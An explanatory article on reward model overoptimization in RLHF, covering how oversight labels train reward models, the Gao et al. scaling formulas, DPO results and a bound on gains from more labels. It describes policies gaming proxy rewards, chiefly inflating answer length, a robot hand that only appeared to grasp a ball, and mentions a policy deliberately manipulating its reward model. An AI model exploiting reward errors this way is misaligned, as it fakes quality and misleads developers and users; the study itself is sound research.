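# Whether Better Oversight Labels Delay Reward Model Overoptimization

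## Oversight labels, reward models and the peak in true reward

When developers train an AI system to score well on a reward model, which is a learned measure of quality, the system improves at first. Past some point, its score can keep rising while its real quality falls, a failure called reward model overoptimization. Developers build the reward model from oversight labels, which are judgements of AI outputs, usually a choice of the better of two answers. More labels, or more accurate ones, might therefore postpone the fall.

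The problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers requests in ways people like.

### From labels to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of RLHF that OpenAI used to make InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model that had learned to predict text, to imitate those answers. Next, for each of many thousands of prompts, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, which were the oversight labels, and finally trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

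In *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF, Lambert illustrates a single label with two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is vague about light, the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator picks the first, and that choice goes into the dataset.

To turn choices into scores, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It assigns each answer a score r, and it assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

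P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the collected labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the loss on that label is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards the order in the label. Only the difference between scores matters, so researchers set the zero by convention, for instance by giving the starting model an average score of 0.

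The reward model is typically itself a language model with an extra final layer that outputs one number. It can score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no person has judged. This makes RLHF practical, because training requires scores for far more answers than people could label. Most of the scores used in training are therefore extrapolations.

### Optimizing against the reward model

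The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Developers have two common ways of pushing a policy towards high scores.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. A larger n means stronger optimization, but the policy's parameters stay fixed. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters, most often with the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times, with each step starting from the policy the previous step produced.

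To say how much optimization has taken place, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀. For a given prompt it is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. At 1 nat, answers from the optimized policy are on (geometric) average about 2.7 times as likely as they were at the start; at 6 nats the factor is about 400. For best-of-n there is a formula that depends only on n:

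KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Picking the better of two answers therefore gives a KL divergence of 0.19 nats, and picking the best of a thousand gives about 5.9. Many graphs use the square root of the KL divergence, written d, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. KL values are only comparable within one method. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that PPO moves a policy through much more KL divergence than best-of-n does.

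Developers often limit this movement by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that PPO maximizes r(answer) − β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes policies trained to summarize Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those that the reward model saw in training. The optimal policy under this penalty is proportional to π₀(answer) × e^(r(answer)/β), so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies, which is one reason why a reward model's accuracy on comparisons does not determine the policy that training produces.

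### The typical curve

The reward model's score is a proxy for the quality that developers care about, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, which began as Charles Goodhart's observation about economic statistics: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." To study the effect, experimenters need a measure to treat as true quality, and asking people to judge every version of a policy is expensive. Many experiments use a gold reward instead, often the score of a much larger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), one such model both labels the training comparisons and grades the resulting policies.

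Plotted against KL divergence or d, the proxy score and the gold reward both start at zero. The proxy score rises throughout. The gold reward rises less steeply, flattens, peaks and then declines. Overoptimization is the stage after the gold peak, when the proxy score keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Nobody can see the gold curve outside an experiment, so a training run can look healthy after its gold reward has peaked.

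Selecting answers for their high scores also selects answers whose scores are too high by mistake, so the top scorer among a thousand is more likely to be overrated than an average answer. The policy also drifts away from the kind of answer that people labelled, and the reward model's scores become less reliable as it does. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* how overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy earns higher scores from the reward model even on new prompts, but those scores no longer track what users want.

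Answer length is the standard example. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that exploiting writing style, especially length, is the most common way for a policy to raise its score without improving its answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a dataset of human judgements of long answers to questions, in which people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. They trained a reward model on that data, and its scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. PPO then increased the average answer from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

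This still happens with newer systems. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that after training with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the average answer from Qwen3-8B, an open model, grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343 on one chat benchmark. *One Bias After Another* (2026) also finds that some recent reward models overcorrect and give verbose answers lower scores.

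### Two gaps

Longer answers can be more informative, and many users like them. Whether a reward for length is a mistake depends on which of two comparisons one makes.

A reward model can favour length more than people do. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the team's reward models ranked it higher only 62.6% of the time. That model was trained on a limited number of comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries, and it generalised badly beyond them.

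One can also compare the labels with what people want. A hurried labeller may choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, then change their mind after checking. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier summarization project whose summaries the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor. The labels can also come from the wrong people. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and not with any broader notion of human values. People's preferences also drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF course covers these difficulties.

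Both gaps can make true reward peak and then fall. An experiment with a gold reward model normally shows only the gap between the reward model and its labels, because the same gold model defines the true reward and generates the labels. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Four properties of labels

"Better labels" can mean several things, and they bear on the two gaps differently.

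The plainest is number. With few comparisons, a reward model picks up accidents of the sample, and additional labels dilute them.

Labels also contain random errors, or label noise, as when a labeller misreads an answer or clicks the wrong button. Suppose that careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and that one label in ten is reversed by chance. A then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Its lead is smaller, but with enough labels a reward model can still recover the order, so random error acts much like a shortage of labels. Labellers can also disagree because their opinions differ. In the summarization project, the researchers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and some of their disagreement was presumably of this kind.

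Systematic label error is a consistent gap between the labels and what people want, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce it. If labellers habitually overrate confident or lengthy answers, a million labels will reflect that habit more precisely than a thousand. A reward model that fits those labels perfectly will also overrate such answers, and optimizing a policy against it will push the policy toward them.

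The last factor is coverage, or how well the labelled answers represent those the optimized policy will produce. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from policies that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the labels represented answers from before optimization better than answers from after it. If the longer answer in every labelled pair is also the more informative one, no number of such pairs can show which of the two features people valued, even if the labels are accurate. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, make the general point that comparisons leave the true reward underdetermined whatever the sample size. They also prove that when developers try to remove a single bias from a reward model, no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish success from failure. Developers have to examine the answers that the newly optimized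 policy gives.

A study that triples the number of labels tests something quite different from one that replaces crowdworkers with experts, even if both report on "label quality".

### What it means to delay the peak

The word "delay" is also ambiguous. In a hypothetical case, the gold reward peaks at 1.0 after 10 nats of KL divergence, then falls to 0.5 over the next 10 nats. Better labels might move the peak to 20 nats at the same height, raise it to 1.5 without moving it, or leave the peak unchanged but slow the fall, so that the gold reward drops only to 0.8 over the next 10 nats.

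The KL divergence at which true reward peaks does not determine how much true reward improves. In the 2022 scaling experiments, a larger and a smaller policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less. A peak can also come earlier and be higher.

Which kind of delay is valuable depends on whether developers can reliably find the peak in true reward. If they can find it and stop there, only its height matters, and reaching the same height at a larger KL divergence just makes training longer. Most developers cannot do this. For them, a later peak provides a safety margin, and a slower fall reduces the true reward lost by overshooting.

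### Why the question matters

Stiennon and colleagues could check a summary by reading the post. They expected the mistakes of more capable systems to be harder to spot and more serious, and they wanted to extend human feedback to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Proposals include AI assistants that help a person evaluate an answer; debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge; and recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate harder tasks with help from AI trained on simpler ones. All of them aim mainly to narrow the gap between labels and what people want.

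More accurate oversight labels don't necessarily produce a better model. The labels are used to train a reward model, which has its own errors and limited coverage, and an optimizer then exploits those errors. The gain in accuracy can be lost along the way. Lambert calls overoptimization "fundamental and unavoidable with RLHF" because the reward is always a learned model. Even if Lambert is right that true reward always peaks, it remains unclear how high the peak is and how much it depends on the labels.

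## Experiments with error-free labels: more labels and larger reward models

Human judges would have to make a very large number of judgements to trace the rise and fall of true reward, because neighbouring points on the curve differ only slightly. In 2022 Gao and colleagues therefore used a large reward model instead, and later experiments have often copied their design.

### A reward model in place of people

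The team used the reward model that OpenAI had trained on human rankings for InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters, as the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The starting policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that had learned to imitate human-written answers. It wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model scored both answers. The answer with the higher score was labeled as preferred, however small the difference.

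This produced 100,000 oversight labels. The team set aside 10% for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, or from 1/2,000 to half the size of the gold model. They also trained two smaller proxies but left them out because they were barely better than chance. They then optimized the starting policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and PPO in others, and graded the resulting answers with the gold model.

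These labels are error-free only in the sense that they never contradict the gold score. Two answers whose gold scores differ by 0.01 get the same kind of label as two answers whose scores differ by 2, so a label carries no direct information about the margin. Human labels carry a little of this information, because people split more evenly on close pairs. The team tried to imitate this by picking each winner at random, with odds that depended on the gold scores, but the results were noisier, so they kept the fixed labels. To compensate, they rescaled each proxy's scores after the experiments so that its confidence matched the gold model's as closely as possible. They also scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold reward of 1 is an improvement of one standard deviation over the starting policy.

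### The gold reward falls although every label is correct

Gold reward showed the typical rise and fall under both optimization methods. Gao and colleagues gave one example of what best-of-n selects as n grows, using a proxy with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as the prompt.

| Answers sampled (n) | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold reward |
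|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers to choose from, the correct one, the sponge, had the highest proxy score. With thirty, a wrong answer scored higher, and the sponge could not be chosen again in any larger sample, because adding answers can only replace the winner with one that has a still higher proxy score. Results for single questions are erratic, as they are here, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

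The last row also shows a limit of the method. The gold model scores the pothole slightly above the sponge, so the experiment treats the pothole as the better answer, though anyone who knows the riddle would disagree. This is an example of the gap between labels and what people want. In an online post about the paper, Gao and colleagues wrote that most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective plausibly lies in this gap.

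Every label agreed with the gold reward and the gold reward still fell, so accurate labels alone do not remove the peak. In this experiment, the problem must come from what the reward model learns from the labels. A small proxy may be unable to reproduce the gold model's scoring. Even a large one has seen only 90,000 comparisons, too few to determine the score of every possible answer. Those comparisons were also between ordinary answers from the policy, whereas best-of-1,000 sampling picks answers that the policy rarely gives.

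The study does not measure how much label accuracy matters. That would require comparing proxies trained on labels with known errors to proxies trained on correct ones, and all the published curves come from correct labels. We therefore cannot conclude from them that accuracy is unimportant, or estimate how much gold reward a developer would lose if one label in ten were wrong.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues warn that a synthetic experiment gives only a lower bound on overoptimization and probably understates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. They also mention that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, an answer that exploits it will raise both scores and look like a real improvement.

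### Formulas for the gold curve

The team then looked for a formula that gives the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling they settled on

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning on

R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers estimate the constants α and β separately for each reward model. In both formulas, a larger α makes the gold reward climb faster, and a larger β makes the climb slow sooner. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty in PPO, which is often also written as β.) Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of Goodhart effect.

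The evidence for the best-of-n formula is fairly strong. The team chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats, and the new points fell close to the formula's predictions.

The team say that the reinforcement learning formula probably does not hold near the origin, because −log d grows without limit as d approaches zero, so the curve would have to start out vertical. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removes the problem, but that version extrapolated much worse to large distances. They also tried a version with a power of d, which added a third constant, but the best-fitting powers were so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one.

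Best-of-n and PPO need separate formulas because KL divergence grows much faster in PPO. In best-of-n sampling, it grows only with the logarithm of n, but the team found that in PPO it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth may be unrelated to reward, since a policy can change its wording without altering either the gold or the proxy score. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of against d, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak gold reward.

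They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. It grows roughly linearly with d at large distances, but a linear fit does not extrapolate well. Estimating α and β requires measurements of the gold reward, so developers without a gold model cannot use the formulas to locate their peak.

### Where the peak lies and how high it is

Given α and β, finding the peak takes a line of calculus. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

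d* = α/2β, with height R* = α²/4β

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), with height R* = βd*

A chart in the paper's appendix shows the predicted best-of-n peak for each reward model size. Its caption gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the location of the peak, and the maximum score is α²/4β. It is unclear from the caption which of the two the chart plots.

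As an invented example, suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a height of 1.25, and a developer would reach it by sampling about 1,400 answers per prompt. If a better reward model halves β to 0.1, the peak moves to d = 5, or 25 nats, and its height doubles to 2.5. Reaching that peak would take about 2 × 10^11 answers per prompt, which is impractical.

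In this example, the better reward model moves the peak to an impractically large n, so the doubled height is mostly theoretical. The developer still gains at practical values of n. At n = 1,000, the gold reward is 1.25 with the old reward model and 1.84 with the new one. This is the improvement that matters to a developer who would never have passed the peak anyway.

Rearranging the best-of-n formula shows what happens beyond the peak:

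R = R* − β(d − d*)²

Overshooting the peak by one unit of d lowers the gold reward by β, and overshooting by two units lowers it by 4β. The gold reward returns to zero at twice the peak's distance, which is four times its KL divergence. In the example, the curve with β = 0.2 returns to zero at 25 nats, where the curve with β = 0.1 peaks.

Under this formula, if only β falls, the peak comes later and is higher, and the decline is gentler. Changing α as well can produce other combinations. For example, doubling both constants raises the peak but leaves it at the same distance. Halving α and cutting β by three quarters doubles the distance to the peak and leaves its height unchanged.

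The reinforcement learning peak is more sensitive to β than the best-of-n peak, because its formula has β inside an exponential. Again with invented numbers, let α be 1 and let β fall by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4. The reinforcement learning peak moves from about 7.4 nats to about 20, and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Under the best-of-n formula, the same change would multiply the KL divergence at the peak by about 1.6 and the height by 1.25. Modest changes in a reward model can therefore move a reinforcement learning peak much further than they raise or lower it.

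### Larger reward models trained on the same number of labels

Gao and colleagues varied only the size of the proxy reward model, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both optimization methods, and each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameters lowered β by roughly the same amount.

For reinforcement learning, one value of α worked for every proxy, so the fitted curves for small and large reward models differed only in β. By the formula for the peak, lowering β with α fixed moves the peak to a larger d, and also raises it if the peak lies beyond d = 1. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly with size. These trends were regular enough that the team could estimate the gold peak for a reward model of a given size from reward models of other sizes.

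Every proxy in this comparison was trained on the same number of equally accurate labels, yet the peaks differed. How far a developer can optimize therefore depends on the reward model as well as the labels. This makes it harder to compare studies of label quality that used reward models of different sizes.

Extending this trend to larger reward models calls for caution. If β kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it would reach zero at some finite size, and the formulas would then have no peak. The experiments cannot show whether this happens. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, which is in the range where the synthetic method is most likely to understate overoptimization.

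### More labels for the same reward model

To test the effect of the number of labels, the team fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the gold model, and varied how many comparisons it was trained on. With more comparisons, the gold reward was higher and overoptimization was lower. For best-of-n, they also tested every combination of proxy size and data size. Above a minimum amount of data, every proxy improved with more data, and larger proxies generally improved faster.

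That minimum was about 2,000 comparisons, below which a proxy of any size did hardly better than guessing. After 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out comparisons was 0.686, while a model that always gives each answer a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2).

The team suspected that the proxies might just need more training steps, whatever the data. To test this, they trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons and, separately, for one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. Four passes over the smaller set lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not change the gold score. One pass over the larger set lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score. So the improvement came from training on new comparisons rather than from taking more steps.

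Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxy reward models did not reach the threshold with fewer comparisons. They say this result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an accident of their set-up, so developers should not treat 2,000 comparisons as a minimum for every task.

The effect of data size is also less orderly than the effect of reward model size. The constants α and β improved with more data, but not along a clean curve, and the paper gives no formula relating them to data size. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) set out to find a scaling law for dataset size, using a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

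More labels and a larger reward model both help, so a developer might want to know whether one can substitute for the other. Gao and colleagues guessed that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through size or data. If so, a developer could predict robustness from the loss and spend money on whichever of the two lowered it more cheaply. The team plotted loss against the score at n = 1,000 and called the result weak evidence for the guess.

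The guess may not hold in general. The held-out comparisons come from the same kind of answers as the training set, so the test gives little information about the unusual answers that strong optimization finds. Lamparth and colleagues' proof that no fixed set of answers can confirm the removal of a bias also supports this doubt. The evidence covers only best-of-n, up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats).

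### Larger policies and the KL penalty

Neither a larger policy nor a KL penalty changed the gold curve in the way that one might have expected.

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy overoptimizes sooner, as it might if it found the proxy's mistakes faster. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward, but the gap between proxy score and gold reward was nearly the same for both, and gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. At these scales, the location of the peak seems to depend much more on the reward model than on the policy, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. They also say that none of their policies was capable enough to manipulate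 the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas might not hold for a policy that was.

The effect of the KL penalty was more surprising, because the penalty is the standard protection against overoptimization. The team had set it to zero in the main PPO experiments. When they turned it on and varied its strength, the gold reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL divergence. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, but the gold reward there was the same as an unpenalized policy would have had at that distance, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

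At any given distance, penalized policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones, but none of the extra score reflected real improvement. Someone who watched only the proxy score would have thought that the penalty made optimization more efficient.

If this result is general, penalties help a developer choose a stopping point, but only changes to the reward model and its labels can raise the curve itself. It may not be general, though. In replies to readers of their post, Gao and colleagues said that the result depended on the training settings and that they were less confident in it than in the rest of the paper, although they had also seen it in other environments. One reader argued that it must fail eventually, because a very large proxy with plenty of data would closely match the gold model, and a better proxy score would then mean a better gold reward. They guessed in reply that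 penalized runs take many more steps than unpenalized runs to cover the same distance and that the extra steps exploit the proxy further. In that case, the difference in proxy score would disappear as reward models improved.

### Methods with no separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels. The best-known way of doing this is direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength b. Solving that formula for the reward gives, up to a constant,

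r(answer) = b log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

An answer's reward thus measures how much more likely the policy has become to give it. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy to fit the labels. DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so one might hope that overoptimization would disappear.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use differently shaped losses. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven penalty strengths for each. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When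 the penalty was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse with further training.

The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these curves well when GPT-4's verdicts replaced the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data do not favour either formula.

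Model size mattered more here than it had for policies in the 2022 experiments. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest one, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. This is probably because the policy in a direct method also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy has the same benefit as a larger proxy. Smaller models also relied more on answer length, a simple feature to learn. When Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, the trade-off between KL divergence and quality changed, but overoptimization remained.

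Their results also bear on the guess that held-out loss predicts robustness. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implied reward's accuracy on comparisons had much relation to summary quality. For IPO there was a weak relation, but it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures and disappeared among models of the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues propose poor coverage as the explanation. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B and another preferring B to A. The loss depends only on how likely A is relative to B. Any policy that gives A and B equally often therefore fits the labels as well as possible, even one that almost always answers C, which nobody has judged. In a toy environment where the researchers could track every possible sequence of choices, all three methods moved substantial probability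 onto sequences absent from the data.

Because people made the labels in the Reddit dataset, this study cannot repeat the 2022 test with error-free labels. It shows that the same curve appears without a separate reward model. Later work on the direct methods has also concentrated on coverage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes an algorithm that uses deliberately pessimistic estimates of how much better one answer is than another. Its guarantee requires more comparisons when the data cover a good policy's answers less well.

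## How far the peak moves with the number of labels

Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward improve as they added comparisons, but they had no formula for the improvement. Aouad and colleagues propose that the highest true reward a developer can reach grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. They derive this rule from a simplified model of labelling and then test its shape with a large gold reward model.

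### Answers, prompts and labels in the model

The model starts with a large stock of possible answers. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ (here a number, not the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry formula). Each answer has the same probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. When p is high, the same answers are relevant to many prompts, so labels for one prompt help with others. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of how well labels generalize.

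Annotators compare M pairs of answers. Whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the prompts that users will send later. When a prompt arrives, the starting policy picks a relevant answer without any information about rewards, so it earns μ on average. The optimized policy can use every label. Its gain is the average true reward that it earns beyond μ, and its KL divergence from the starting policy must stay within a budget K. Under these conditions, no policy can gain more than

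σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

While K is smaller than log(1 + 2pM), further optimization can raise the gain. Once K is larger, only more labels can.

### Why optimization and labels both limit the gain

The part of the formula that involves K comes from a problem in statistics. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) considered a researcher who computes many estimates and reports the most striking one, such as the highest correlation between any gene and weight loss. They proved that the reported estimate exceeds the true value by at most σ√(2I) on average, where I is the information, in nats, that the choice of estimate carries about the noise in the data. Choosing the largest of m independent normal draws makes I equal to log m, which gives the well-known bound σ√(2 log m).

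Choosing a good answer obeys the same mathematics as choosing a lucky estimate. The proof for the KL budget has four steps:

1. A standard inequality compares two policies. For any quantity f, its average under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the starting policy.
2. Let f be t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without knowledge of the rewards, so its reward is an ordinary normal draw, and the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2).
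3. Putting these together, t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, so gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit when the reward model is perfect. The best of 1,000 random answers is on average 3.24σ better than a typical one, and the limit at its KL divergence of 5.9 nats is 3.44σ.

The limit from the labels comes from counting the answers that annotators have seen:

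1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those earns μ on average.
2. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the lead over μ of the best answer that is both labelled and relevant to the prompt (or zero if none beats μ). On average, at most 2pM labelled answers are relevant.
3. The value of e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(reward − μ)) over those answers. Its average is therefore at most (1 + 2pM) × e^(t²σ²/2).
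4. The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponential. Taking logarithms gives gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that labels can produce a gain of this order. In their construction, annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which produces a complete ranking. For each prompt, the policy picks the best of a random group of relevant ranked answers, with the group small enough to fit the KL budget. When K and M are large, the gain is almost σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of up to about √2.

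The construction uses labels inefficiently, ranking only 44 answers with 1,000 labels. A knockout tournament could find the best of 1,001 answers with the same number of labels, but it would require seeing early results before choosing later pairs, which the model does not allow.

### What a thousandfold increase buys

If we ignore p and the other constants, the attainable gain grows as √(log M). Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 1,000,000 doubles log M, so the gain rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The useful KL budget rises by log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

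The full formula gives somewhat different percentages, because the starting point depends on p. The table shows the upper limit on the gain and the budget at which that limit stops rising.

| Labels (M) | Limit on gain, p = 1 | Budget, p = 1 | Limit on gain, p = 0.01 | Budget, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats |
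| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 nats | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 nats | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats |

A thousandfold increase in labels raises the limit by 38% when p = 1 and by 80%, from a lower base, when p = 0.01. The budget rises by about 6.9 nats in both cases.

More labels therefore move the peak much further than they raise it. Using the extra distance also takes much more compute. In best-of-n sampling, each additional nat multiplies n by about 2.7, so a developer with a thousand times as many labels has to sample about a thousand times as many answers per prompt to get the full benefit.

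The theory is a better guide to how the budget should grow with the number of labels than to its size. With 1,000 labels and p = 1, the upper limit stops rising at 7.6 nats, but the guaranteed gain stops rising at 3.8 nats. In best-of-n sampling, these budgets correspond to about 5,400 and about 120 answers, respectively.

### Random errors in the labels

The upper limit is the same whether the labels are perfect or contain random errors, because the proof uses the number of answers that appear in the dataset and does not depend on whether the annotators chose correctly.

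To find out what noisy labels can achieve, Aouad and colleagues assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with a noise scale s, so that a reward difference of s counts as a lead of one point. They again compare every pair in a fixed set of answers, but rank each answer by the fraction of its comparisons it wins. An answer in a set of 1,000 has 999 opponents, so most of the noise averages out. As the set grows, the average gap between the answer the policy picks and the best one in the set shrinks to zero. Random noise therefore lowers the constant in front of the formula and raises the number of labels a developer needs, but the gain still grows as √(log M).

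The theorem gives little idea of how many more labels that is. If s equals σ, the error term in the proof stays above one standard deviation of reward until the dataset has about 10^70 labels. This worst-case estimate must be very loose, because noisy labels work in experiments with far fewer labels than that.

### A plateau instead of a fall

In this model, the gain levels off when K exceeds what the labels can support, whereas the gold reward falls in experiments.

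The difference comes from the reward model. Aouad and colleagues assume an ideal one, the posterior mean, which scores each answer at its expected true reward given all the labels. An answer that nobody has compared scores μ, and one that won its only comparison scores 0.56σ above μ if the labels are error-free. A policy's expected proxy score therefore always equals its expected true reward. A larger KL budget still allows every policy that a smaller one did, so the best policy's expected proxy score cannot fall as the budget grows, and neither can its expected true reward.

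A neural network trained on the same labels has no such guarantee, and may score an unfamiliar answer higher than any answer in its training data. When every label matches the gold reward, as in the 2022 experiments, the fall must come from such departures from the ideal reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed best-of-n sampling with an imperfect reward model, whose quality they measured by its average squared error on the starting policy's answers. They proved that true reward declines once n passes a threshold, because a reward model with a small average error can still make large errors on rare answers. If the reward model wildly overrates one answer in 10,000, best-of-100 sampling draws such an answer about 1% of the time, best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time, and best-of-100,000 almost always.

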